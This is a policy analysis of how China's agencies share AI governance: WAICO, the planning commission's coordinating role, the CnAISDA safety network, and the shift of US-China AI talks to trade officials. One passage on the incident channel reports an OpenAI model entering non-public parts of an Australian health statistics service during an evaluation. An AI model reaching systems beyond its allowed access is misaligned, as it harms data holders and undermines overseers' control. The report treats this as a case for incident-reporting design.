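The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026 in a one-sentence decision, after the government's representative had signed it in Shanghai. At the same session, lawmakers removed Li Lecheng as head of MIIT, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). No public evidence connects the two votes, but MIIT handles many of the technical standards that WAICO is meant to discuss.

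Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify and that WAICO now had 38 founding members, Xinhua reported. He said China would keep working to get the organisation running, focusing on practical cooperation and training for developing countries. Russia followed on 18 November, when Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin's government accepted the agreement, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti. The government also ordered Russia's foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government.

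The public record suggests that China's Foreign Ministry ran the preparations. Ma presented the plan, Wang signed the agreement, assistant minister Liu Bin watched five of the later signatures, and the ministry's spokesperson has answered questions about progress. Foreign governments have dealt with the ministry at each step. But officials' public roles are weak evidence of who did the drafting. MIIT or the NDRC could have supplied the parts on standards and industry, and Shanghai could have worked on the practical arrangements, without appearing at a ceremony.

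It is unclear who will staff WAICO's Secretariat. The organisation was still settling its leadership in August 2026, according to SESEC. If most of the staff are diplomats, WAICO may concentrate on training courses and declarations, which the Foreign Ministry already organises. Staff from MIIT's institutes would probably put more effort into standards. Shanghai might provide premises and local employees, but this would give it little say over the agenda unless those employees also took senior posts.

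Shanghai already hosts the headquarters of the New Development Bank, which the BRICS countries founded, on its former World Expo site. The bank brings the city foreign staff and official visitors, but its member governments decide its loans. WAICO could easily work the same way.

### The case that Shanghai shapes policy

Audrye Wong's *More than Peripheral* (2018) gives the best reason to take Shanghai's influence seriously. It argues that Chinese provinces can affect foreign policy in three ways. They can try out an approach that Beijing later adopts ("trailblazing"), use a national policy to win money and projects for themselves ("carpetbagging"), or resist central policies that would hurt them. Yunnan, for example, promoted cooperation with its neighbours along the Mekong, and Hainan pursued its own economic interests in the South China Sea.

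Shanghai spent years building up an AI conference before the Foreign Ministry became a host, so the diplomats did not have to start one. But four central agencies co-hosted the conference from its first year, and Xi Jinping sent it a letter that same year. Shanghai may have shown that the event could attract foreign guests, but the central government was involved in the experiment from the start.

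"Carpetbagging" describes WAICO better. Once the leadership wanted an international AI body, Shanghai had strong reasons to ask to host it, since it already had a large conference, a state-backed laboratory and a recent instruction from Xi. Hosting could bring more central government money and official visits. There is no public record of such a request, so this is an inference from Shanghai's interests.

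WAICO's aims also fit the city's industrial plans. In December 2024 Shanghai adopted a plan to spread AI through its economy, with targets for computing power and about 50 sets of open training data for different industries. An organisation that promotes open-source AI and compatible systems could help Shanghai companies find foreign users.

The agreement suits Shanghai's interests, but it also suits those of national agencies and other cities. MIIT wants Chinese standards to spread, the NDRC promotes Chinese AI projects abroad, and the Foreign Ministry wants developing countries to have better access to the technology. Companies in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shenzhen would benefit from common standards as much as those in Shanghai. If Shanghai had shaped the agreement to suit itself, some of its terms should help the city more than other Chinese cities, but the only clear example is the location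 of the headquarters.

The influence of personal ties is harder to judge. Li Qiang knew the conference and Shanghai's AI industry well, and he could have favoured the city without any formal lobbying by his successors there. His years in Shanghai would then have affected a national decision, which is a kind of local influence. But he made the proposal as premier, and Shanghai was a sensible choice regardless of his ties to it.

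### The case that Beijing decides

China has spread its international technology events and organisations across several cities. The World Internet Conference meets in Wuzhen, the 2026 APEC summit went to Shenzhen, and APEC's digital ministers met in Chengdu. Beijing has the World Data Organization. SESEC pairs it with WAICO, describing a northern centre for data and a southern one for AI. This looks more like the central government distributing projects than cities making foreign policy.

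The legal documents support the same conclusion. Shanghai was a founder of the UN-backed industrial AI centre that opened there in 2025, but it has no such role in WAICO. The national government signed the WAICO agreement, the national legislature ratified it, and other countries notify Beijing when they accept it.

A local government needs to do little to take part in AI diplomacy. At a UN-linked meeting in Xi'an in August 2026, for example, Zhao Gang, the governor of Shaanxi province, spoke alongside Sun Xiaobo and the UN's deputy secretary-general, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The head of the UN's agency for cities also attended.

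Xi'an was the starting point of the ancient Silk Road, so Sun adapted his speech to the city, saying that "tokens", the small pieces of text that language models process, had replaced the road's courier stations as links between civilisations. In the rest of the speech, he made the ministry's usual case that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. The choice of host city influenced the theme and brought in a governor, but it did not change the ministry's message.

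Shanghai has much more to offer than Xi'an. It has an annual conference, an AI laboratory and now a permanent organisation, WAICO, so its officials will meet foreign delegations all year and may learn early what other governments want. They could pass that on to Beijing or propose projects for WAICO to run. Moving the conference after so many years would be inconvenient for the Foreign Ministry, which gives the city some bargaining power over practical matters such as dates, venues and which companies exhibit.

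This influence probably does not extend to China's positions on safety, sovereignty or the UN. Shanghai's officials benefit from friendly foreign visitors and a growing AI industry, and those positions are compatible with both. The city's influence would be easier to judge if WAICO's members asked for something that could hurt local companies, such as outside safety tests before a model's release. They have not publicly asked for anything like this so far.

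## Who settles disagreements between the agencies?

If WAICO's members asked for outside safety tests, Chinese agencies would probably disagree about how to respond. The Foreign Ministry (MFA) might want to please the members, the industry ministry (MIIT) might worry about the cost to companies, and the internet regulator (CAC) might insist on writing the tests itself. Agencies of equal rank cannot overrule each other. The planning commission (NDRC) has reportedly been responsible for coordinating them since 2023, and disputes it cannot settle would have to go to the Party leaders above them.

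### The planning commission's unannounced job

The NDRC plans the economy and has a large say over public funding. Before 2023, its work on AI was mostly about computing infrastructure, including a programme to build data centres in western China, where land and electricity are cheaper. Sheehan writes that ChatGPT changed this. China's leaders, alarmed by the gap with the United States, reconsidered how tightly to control technology companies and how much to help them grow. They apparently then asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries.

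No public document describes who settles disagreements between the agencies. Sheehan has heard that a deputy head of the NDRC leads a working group from across the government, but he could not confirm it. Asia Society describes a reported leading group on the semiconductor industry, with its office at the NDRC. Huang Ru, a chip scientist and deputy head of the NDRC, leads the part of the group that deals with AI. These may be two accounts of the same arrangement. Neither account gives an example of a dispute that the group settled.

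The NDRC's signature on regulations is better documented, but its second place among the signatories of the 2023 rules on generative AI (CAC Order No. 15) is weaker evidence of its influence than it seems. The agencies after the CAC are listed in the State Council's usual order, which puts the NDRC before the education, science, industry and police ministries.

The NDRC signs some of China's AI rules but not others. It signed the April 2026 rules on human-like AI, which cover services that imitate a person's character and keep up an emotional exchange with users. The other signatories were the CAC, MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator, according to a translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026). The rules took effect in July (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*). The NDRC did not sign the March 2025 rules on labelling AI-generated content,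 which Mok (2025), in *Measures for Labeling Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, attributes to the CAC, MIIT, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator.

An agency that signs a rule has agreed to the text but may not have written it. The CAC's leadership approved the generative AI rules at its own meeting on 23 May 2023, and the order, dated 10 July, records the other six agencies' consent. The gap left time for bargaining. Duan, Cai and Jin, lawyers at the firm Han Kun, point out in *平衡与发展* (2023) that the final text exempted companies that only develop models or use them internally. As an economic planner, the NDRC would probably have welcomed this change, but the lawyers link it to public comments, and no public record shows what the NDRC asked for.

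The CAC also keeps a coordinating role in its own field. In its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI, which it published alone, the CAC named itself the national coordinator for such services.

### A written mandate for AI+

In August 2025 the State Council gave the NDRC an official coordinating role in the AI+ initiative. In its plan, the State Council (2025) told the NDRC to "strengthen overall coordination" and told every region and department to carry out the initiative. The government wants more than 70% of people or organisations to be using AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030, but the plan gives no method for measuring this.

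AI+ covers science, industry, consumption, daily life, government and global cooperation. Like China's diplomats, the plan supports the UN as the main channel for governing AI. It also calls for help to developing countries, open-source technology, and systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. On paper, the NDRC, the economic planner, therefore coordinates an initiative that overlaps with the work of both the Foreign Ministry and the CAC. Days after the plan, the NDRC issued its own roadmap, with funding, reforms and measures against "disorderly competition", according to Zhu in *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap for Rolling Out National AI+ Action*.

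The NDRC has since become more visible in diplomacy. Xinhua's *China to host 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai in July* (2026) reported that its deputy head, Zhou Haibing, told the press in June 2026 that AI governance affects the future of humanity. At the World AI Conference on 17 July, the NDRC and other departments released an action plan for international cooperation in eight areas, including data, computing power, standards, governance and ethics, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026). China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that the plan encourages countries to build open-source AI communities together.

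China released two such plans that day, though it might have released only one if the NDRC were coordinating closely. The second, on AI ethics, came out under the guidance of MIIT and "relevant parties", according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). It also covers risk control and help for developing countries, and MIIT promised to carry it out with international organisations. The two agencies may have agreed to divide the work, with MIIT taking ethics because it leads on the domestic ethics rule, or each may have wanted its own document to announce in Shanghai.

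The NDRC may also influence WAICO. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls the NDRC's plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list", although the plan does not name WAICO. If Trivium is right, the NDRC could supply much of WAICO's programme while diplomats deal with its members.

### Four leaders with overlapping portfolios

No leader below Xi Jinping is in charge of all of China's AI policy. The table lists the main responsibilities of four senior officials, as Sheehan and Asia Society describe them.

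| Leader | Position | Responsibilities that touch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cai Qi | Politburo Standing Committee, ranked fifth | Chairs the Party's cyberspace commission, above the CAC, and sits on its national security commission |
| Ding Xuexiang | Politburo Standing Committee, ranked sixth; executive vice premier | Chairs the Party's science commission; oversees the NDRC and the finance ministry in the government |
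| He Lifeng | Politburo; vice premier | Runs the office of the Party's economic commission; oversees finance and trade talks with Washington |
| Zhang Guoqing | Politburo; vice premier | Oversees industry, including MIIT, and state-owned companies |

These portfolios suggest where a dispute would go, although no published record traces an AI dispute all the way up the hierarchy. If the NDRC and the science ministry (MOST) disagreed about research money, Ding could decide, because he is above both. A dispute between the NDRC and MIIT would involve Ding and Zhang, who both serve in the government led by Premier Li Qiang. Disputes between the CAC and MIIT would be harder to settle, because the CAC answers to Cai through the Party, while MIIT answers to Zhang through the government. A serious dispute between them over testing models might have to go to the Standing Committee or to Xi himself.

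Ding formally oversees the NDRC, but He Lifeng has personal ties to it. He worked there from 2014 to 2022, first as a deputy head and then as head. Sheehan describes its current head, Zheng Shanjie, as He's protégé, and Asia Society believes that He's network still has influence there. The officials' careers are public, but He's continuing influence is the analysts' judgement. Sheehan says he does not know what overall effect the NDRC's ties to so many leaders have.

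Appointments can also help settle a dispute. The National Data Administration took some power over data from the CAC, but its first director came from the CAC. Sheehan thinks this appointment may have been a political compromise.

### The making of CnAISDA

The best-documented disagreement is over how China should respond to foreign AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that study the risks of advanced AI and, in some cases, test models for dangerous abilities. Britain and the United States announced the first two at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. By mid-2025, Britain's had a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews.

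Several well-connected experts wanted a Chinese counterpart. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, Chinese panellists responded warmly when the American physicist Max Tegmark suggested a Chinese institute. The next month, Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and China's only Turing Award winner, told the World AI Conference that people would be "eliminated" by a more powerful new species if they did nothing. Xue Lan and Fu Ying, who both advise the Foreign Ministry, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences were also involved in building what became CnAISDA.

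The agencies faced a deadline because the United States was to host the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes in November 2024, and China did not want to be left out. Sheehan writes that foreign contacts told China it needed its own institute to be considered for an invitation. Chinese officials debated the idea through the late summer and autumn, and Sheehan was told that parts of the bureaucracy, which he does not name, competed to control the new body.

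Some of the rivalry was public. Singer and colleagues describe would-be safety institutes appearing in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites purportedly representing a Chinese safety institute. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the UN that presented a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. He had announced a similarly named network in June and later led a separate institute for the city of Beijing. But these bids came from researchers and cities, and the claim that ministries also competed rests on what people told Sheehan.

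The network met in San Francisco that November with ten members, not including China, although some Chinese experts attended individual sessions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists the explanations that observers offered in private: bureaucracy may have slowed China down, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded countries, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of creating an institute and then not being invited. Bureaucratic rivalry was therefore only one possible cause of the delay.

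In the end, China formed an association of existing bodies. It appeared in Paris in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit, where the official programme called it "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". The government's own delegation, under Zhang, kept a low profile, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*. CnAISDA has eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University;
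- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory;
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both under MIIT.

The Beijing and Shanghai institutes that seemed to be competing for the national role are not on the list, but Zeng is among CnAISDA's experts, and both cities have members. CCID was the most surprising choice, because it does little work on AI safety and mainly supports industry. Singer and colleagues suggest it may provide administrative help or speak for development. The association's name also varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

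A network let the government include several strong institutions without choosing one over the others, as one would expect from a compromise between rivals. China was also following the example of Canada, France and India, which had all spread the work of their safety institutes across existing organisations. A network was cheap and imposed no new requirements on Chinese companies.

### Who owns it, and what has it done?

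CnAISDA does not test models itself, though several members do. Singer and colleagues found no separate staff or budget. It used Tsinghua's address and telephone number, and its website was only in English. This suggests that its main purpose was to talk to foreigners. Its existence also shows that China would discuss advanced AI outside the UN, although Chinese diplomats prefer the UN and CnAISDA's launch document still put it at the centre. The document also called for early warning thresholds for AI that could threaten human existence.

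Accounts of CnAISDA's ties to the government differ. Fu wrote that it had government support but did not name an agency. DigiChina found no clear sign that it was a government office. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues thought the NDRC might be backing it, and in a later article for AI Frontiers they reported that an NDRC official had publicly confirmed the government's support. Sheehan writes that he and others were told CnAISDA is "under the NDRC", though not formally part of the government.

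These accounts are compatible if the NDRC supervises an association that is legally outside the state. The NDRC official's statement is the firmest evidence, but it confirms only that the government supports CnAISDA. The more specific claim comes from conversations, and Sheehan and Singer both work at Carnegie, so they may have heard it from the same people. If the claim is true, the NDRC gained a new link to foreign safety experts while MIIT kept two institutes inside the association.

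Since Paris, CnAISDA has mostly held meetings. It ran several panels at the 2025 World AI Conference. DeepSeek had endorsed the companies' original safety commitments but was missing from the version CnAISDA issued there. On 18 July 2026, CnAISDA organised a closed workshop in Shanghai on testing and standards. More than 70 people came, including conference delegates from Britain and the United States, according to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Yao spoke about misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and AI weakening people's ability to think. He also presented progress on automated safety tests, but his team at Tsinghua had done that work.

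According to the institute's account, CnAISDA represents China in exchanges with safety institutes around the world. The account does not mention membership of the network whose first meeting China missed.

### Those who can test and those who can give orders

Asia Society calls the wider problem an "expertise-authority gap". The people who know most about testing advanced models often lack the authority to make anyone act on the results, and the officials who have that authority often cannot judge the models.

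The Shanghai AI Laboratory trains large models, so its researchers know how to examine one from the inside, and its OpenCompass system compares models on hundreds of tests. But *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports little public evidence that the laboratory can demand to see an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that a bad result would affect a regulator's decision. Companies might also not want a competitor to inspect their models.

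If its researchers found that a commercial model could help an amateur make a pathogen, they could warn the developer, publish the result or tell officials. The CAC could refuse to clear the model for public use, but it would need biologists to judge the finding. The NDRC could call a meeting of the agencies, but it is not a technical body either.

The gap is only partial because the CAC and MIIT both have their own technical bodies. A leader could also give an existing laboratory the power to inspect models without building a new agency. The United States has a similar problem, since its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models through voluntary agreements and cannot stop their release.

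Paul Triolo, a contributor to *Reporting Back*, sees a useful division of labour emerging in China, with researchers in Shanghai building the tests and groups in Beijing working out which risks to test for. But another contributor, Alvin Wang Graylin, heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" still mainly means security and control of information. Chinese developers told him that they treat safety as following government rules. Better tests will change little unless the rules require companies to use them.

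### The security agencies and the armed forces

The Ministry of State Security, the police ministry and the armed forces were absent from the delegation China announced for its 2024 talks with the United States.

The police ministry's role is the easiest to trace. It signed the rules on generative AI, labelling and human-like AI, and its cybersecurity bureau enforces the system that grades companies' networks by how much protection they need. According to Asia Society, the ministry is paying more attention to weaknesses in AI systems. It also stands to gain from AI+, because the State Council wants more use of AI in public security and early warning.

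The Ministry of State Security is China's foreign intelligence service. Sheehan writes that it takes part in testing related to software vulnerabilities, which could give it knowledge that the diplomats lack. The ministry did not sign any of those three sets of AI rules, perhaps because it had little to do with them or because it prefers to work out of sight. Cai's seat on the Party's national security commission is one way the ministry's concerns could reach the top leadership.

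The small groups that follow commercial AI for the armed forces date from 2018, and Asia Society finds that they have kept working through recent military purges. In March 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences removed Liu Guozhi, who led the military's science and technology commission until 2021, from its member list. It is unclear how often military advice changes a civilian rule or a diplomatic text.

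Security officials could matter a great deal in talks about testing. For example, a joint test of hacking skills might reveal what China's intelligence service knows about software flaws, which would give the service good reason to object. Asia Society finds that Chinese laboratories do not seem to have the links with police specialists that would allow secret tests under controlled conditions.

### Is the overlap deliberate?

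Perhaps nobody has settled these overlaps because Xi does not want them settled. Asia Society describes China's system for governing AI as "fragmented by design". It says that agencies check one another's authority, and that since the 2022 Party congress Xi has balanced the portfolios of senior leaders instead of giving one of them the whole AI agenda. An official who controlled AI development, regulation and security would be very powerful. If several officials share the work, Xi hears from all of them and keeps the final decision.

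Triolo also writes that the spread of safety work across many bodies "is not an accident", but he gives a different reason. He sees the same pattern in semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology, where the government combines research, industrial policy and standards through overlapping institutions. In his view, the overlap helps China develop a technology while the best way to govern it is still uncertain.

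Both arguments fit the NDRC's role. The job it has held since 2023 is informal, so leaders can widen it or take it away without announcing anything. It can bring agencies together, but nothing made public gives it the power to overrule the CAC. Both arguments also fit CnAISDA, because the government can use the association abroad and decide later who should test models at home.

But the overlap between agencies is weak evidence that Xi planned it. AI affects factories, schools, weapons and public opinion, so many agencies would have a claim to it under any leader. Asia Society describes much the same confusion in Washington, where nobody suggests that a president planned it. Chinese agencies of equal rank also had trouble coordinating before Xi took power. He may have left existing divisions in place because he found them convenient.

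The arrangement also has drawbacks for the leadership. More than a year passed between Bletchley and the launch of CnAISDA, and China missed the network's first meeting. If Xi had badly wanted a seat, he could presumably have ended the debate sooner. Either the matter never seemed important enough to bring to him, or he was willing to wait.

Officials may have disagreed in July 2026 about how open Chinese AI should be. Xi promoted open AI in his speech at the World AI Conference, but Reuters and the Financial Times reported the same month that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on the country's most advanced models. Heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that nobody in government had pressed them to stop releasing models openly. He offers three explanations: the laboratories had not yet heard, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned controls were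 narrower than the reports implied. If officials did disagree, Xi's speech had not settled the matter.

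## Why did AI talks with the United States move from diplomats to trade officials?

The most likely reason is that Washington gave the talks to its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Beijing in turn chose Vice Premier He Lifeng, already his counterpart in trade negotiations. A department of the Foreign Ministry had led China's side at the first government talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The next AI dialogue, in New York in September 2026, was part of a round of trade talks, and the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) announced it.

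The talks also moved up several ranks, because the vice premier is not a Commerce Ministry official but a Politburo member who runs the office of the Party's economic commission. The Foreign Ministry still comments on the talks in public.

### Geneva, May 2024

The Geneva meeting grew out of a summit between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden in November 2023. The White House said afterwards that the leaders had "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. The Chinese statement was vaguer, as the Carnegie Endowment (2023) pointed out, and listed AI among subjects for cooperation that also included counter-narcotics.

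The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, which also included the main agencies with authority over AI in China. The State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology and a National Security Council official led the American side, according to Asia Society. Sheehan believes the US Commerce Department also took part.

China's own statement after the meeting called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector. Chinese diplomats were therefore willing to raise this trade complaint themselves, although they do not run China's trade negotiations.

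The Geneva talks had no second round. Asia Society argues that the channel did not survive the change of American president mainly because generalists had staffed it, rather than bodies with technical skill and authority over advanced models. The staffing may have made the channel easier to drop, but new administrations often abandon their predecessors' projects, and better-qualified staff might not have saved this one.

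### From Beijing to New York

The new talks began with Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Sheehan writes that Liao Min, a vice-minister of finance, reportedly helped set them up in discussions with Bessent before the summit. China's finance ministry has little to do with AI policy, but it is the US Treasury's natural counterpart. Sheehan thought the ministry might keep a coordinating role, though it is unclear whether it did.

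China listed an AI dialogue among the summit's results but gave no date for it, and the United States issued no similar statement. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found the discussion of AI and chips surprisingly muted. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had joined Trump's delegation at the last minute, and the two countries were deadlocked over sales of the company's H200 chips.

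By July, the governments had still announced few details, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Senior officials in both countries had become more worried about AI since April, when the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model better at cyberattacks than any earlier one. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, told an Asia Society event in San Francisco that talks would also help the United States see where China was going with AI and where it was failing.

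Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng were already in contact about trade. In a July video call, He Lifeng complained about recent American trade curbs, Global Times reported. On 7 September, a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry about reports that AI talks were weeks away. Spokesperson Mao Ning answered that the two sides were in communication about AI. Xinhua's *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通* (2026) contains no further detail.

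The talks took place on 20 September at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI, but that Chinese officials did not respond publicly to the proposal. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the subject in one sentence at the end.

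Four days later, Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yadong called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. He said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent had held it as their countries' "lead persons", according to the state broadcaster CCTV's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). He Lifeng already had that title for trade with the United States, so it is unclear from the title whether he now leads on AI as well.

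| | Geneva, May 2024 | New York, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese lead | Foreign Ministry department for North America and Oceania | Vice Premier He Lifeng |
| Others on the Chinese side | MOST, NDRC, CAC, MIIT, Central Foreign Affairs Commission | Li Chenggang; others unknown |
| American lead | National Security Council and State Department | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| Others on the American side | Commerce Department, according to Sheehan | Trade Representative Jamieson Greer; others unknown |
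| Setting | A separate meeting on AI | The eighth round of trade consultations |

The 2026 column is probably incomplete. Working-level teams continued the New York meetings into Monday, and the CAC or the NDRC may have sent people. If neither did, China discussed AI incidents without any of the agencies that regulate or test AI at home.

### The state visit and the November round

Xi visited Washington later that week. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the "next round" in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

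The White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House also said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (Yonhap, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026), but China's Foreign Ministry kept to "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in public.

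Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that the Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that China was willing to talk to the United States through the dialogue "and other channels". But on 8 October, when a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, ministry spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the Chinese department in charge, which she did not name, according to Beijing Daily's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). Her answer is the clearest public sign that the Foreign Ministry does not run the dialogue. The Commerce Ministry is the obvious candidate, since it had promised to handle follow-up work through the trade mechanism.

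On 10 November, Bessent described the agenda for the next round in remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the meeting between Xi and Trump during the APEC summit in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary did not mention testing before release. The governments had not announced a date for the round by then.

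Xi and Trump met for about an hour on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure it always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. Xinhua did not mention a round of AI talks.

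It is therefore unclear whether the November round took place, who would have represented China, or what the two sides would have agreed. Bessent was due to travel to China for the summit, so he and He Lifeng could have discussed AI there without announcing it, or met later in the month. The trade work is easier to follow. On 19 November the Commerce Ministry announced that a new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video six days earlier, and that its working group on agriculture would meet soon, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). If the ministry runs the AI dialogue, it would presumably announce a round in much the same way.

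### A channel without known staff

The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks so far, but the governments have not said publicly who staffs it, what counts as an incident or what a country should do after a warning.

An incident in June 2026 shows why the definition matters. EconoTimes reported that an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. If the model had entered a Chinese government database instead, Washington might have considered it a company's mistake, too small to report, while Beijing might have seen an American attack. Christopher LaRoche warned of this kind of misreading in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He cited Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as a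 model for crisis communication, but argued that the United States and China lack shared criteria for when to give notice and how to respond.

The two governments' wording could add to the confusion. Bessent speaks of serious incidents involving "SI models". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, but a Chinese official could reasonably take it to mean only the most advanced systems. China's phrase, "AI-related incidents", could cover almost anything, even a self-driving car crash.

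Several Chinese agencies could take an urgent call from the United States about AI. CNCERT, the computer emergency centre under the CAC, would probably understand a cyber incident best. The Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control deals with the risk of escalation, and the trade team knows the Americans. Each option has a drawback. A trade negotiator who received a warning at night would have to find someone able to judge it, and CNCERT would need permission to share anything sensitive with a foreign government. China may have privately decided which agency would take the call.

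### What the Commerce Ministry brings

MOFCOM's powers over trade talks and export controls matter in dealing with Washington because China can restrict goods that American companies need. In October 2025 China suspended export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Stanciuc reported that the suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026, the same day as the tariff truce. The two countries have since extended the truce to 10 January 2027.

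The ministry wants lower tariffs, steady trade and fewer American limits on what Chinese companies can buy. It has much less to do with AI safety. It did not sign the rules on generative AI, labelling or human-like AI, and other agencies test models. Sheehan's guide to who does what in Chinese AI policy mentions the ministry in only half a sentence, on export controls.

The trade mechanism gives MOFCOM a role in AI governance, where it had little standing. The ministry may value that role, since AI chips are now among the most disputed goods in the trade relationship. But no public evidence shows that it asked for the AI dialogue. It may have announced the talks only because its spokesperson gives the briefings on every trade round.

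### Matching the Americans

The order of events is the strongest evidence that Beijing was matching Washington's choice of officials. Trump had given Bessent authority over the trade negotiations that led to the AI dialogue, according to Asia Society, and Bessent had long been interested in AI. Bessent was reportedly discussing the dialogue with Liao before the May summit. Soon after the summit, and four months before Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York, Sheehan called He the "most logical counterpart" if Bessent led for the United States.

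China's choice in 2024 fits the same pattern. The United States sent officials from the White House and the State Department, and China put its diplomats for North America in charge. Both times, the Chinese lead came from the body that normally deals with the American officials involved.

Matching the American lead does not fully explain China's choice, though. China could have accepted Bessent as the American lead and still sent a diplomat or the head of the NDRC. Sheehan thought the NDRC would be a logical lead because it coordinates AI policy, and he saw a strong possibility that the Foreign Ministry would get the job. Beijing may even have suggested the Treasury route, since China announced the dialogue in May while Washington kept quiet.

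### A shorter way to the top

He Lifeng also has better access to China's leaders than the head of a Foreign Ministry department. He runs the office of the Party's economic commission, which Xi chairs, with Premier Li Qiang as vice chair. If an American proposal needed their decision, he could take it to them himself.

But this explains the rank of China's negotiator better than the choice of a trade official. Foreign Minister Wang Yi is also on the Politburo, so he could have led the talks if Beijing had wanted only someone senior.

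Vice Premier He Lifeng's ties to domestic agencies may have mattered more. He used to run the NDRC, and a protégé runs it now. The diplomats in Geneva could bring other agencies to the talks but could not direct them, whereas He Lifeng might at least persuade the NDRC, the coordinating agency, to act. There is no public example of him doing so on AI, and his known duties are mostly economic.

### Bargaining over chips

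Beijing had a reason to want AI discussed alongside trade, because its negotiators could then try to exchange cooperation on AI risks for looser American controls on chips.

If that was the plan, it had not worked by September. Greer said the New York talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which Stanciuc describes as the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Greer had a reason to say this, since American critics would have attacked any hint of a concession, and the Chinese accounts do not address the point. But Beijing accepted both the dialogue and the incident channel within days, without any announced change to the chip rules and without publicly making such a change a condition.

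The chip dispute continued in November. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, the United States signed an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Asked about it, Mao Ning said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form "closed and exclusive small circles", according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). As in Geneva, China complained about technology through a diplomat, but it would need trade officials to negotiate.

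The need to match Bessent is a simpler explanation for Beijing keeping AI in the trade channel than a long-term plan to wait for a better moment to raise chips. Such a plan is possible, but there is no direct evidence for it. It would fit the view of George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, who told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and that early results could build trust.

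### Did a new lead change the substance?

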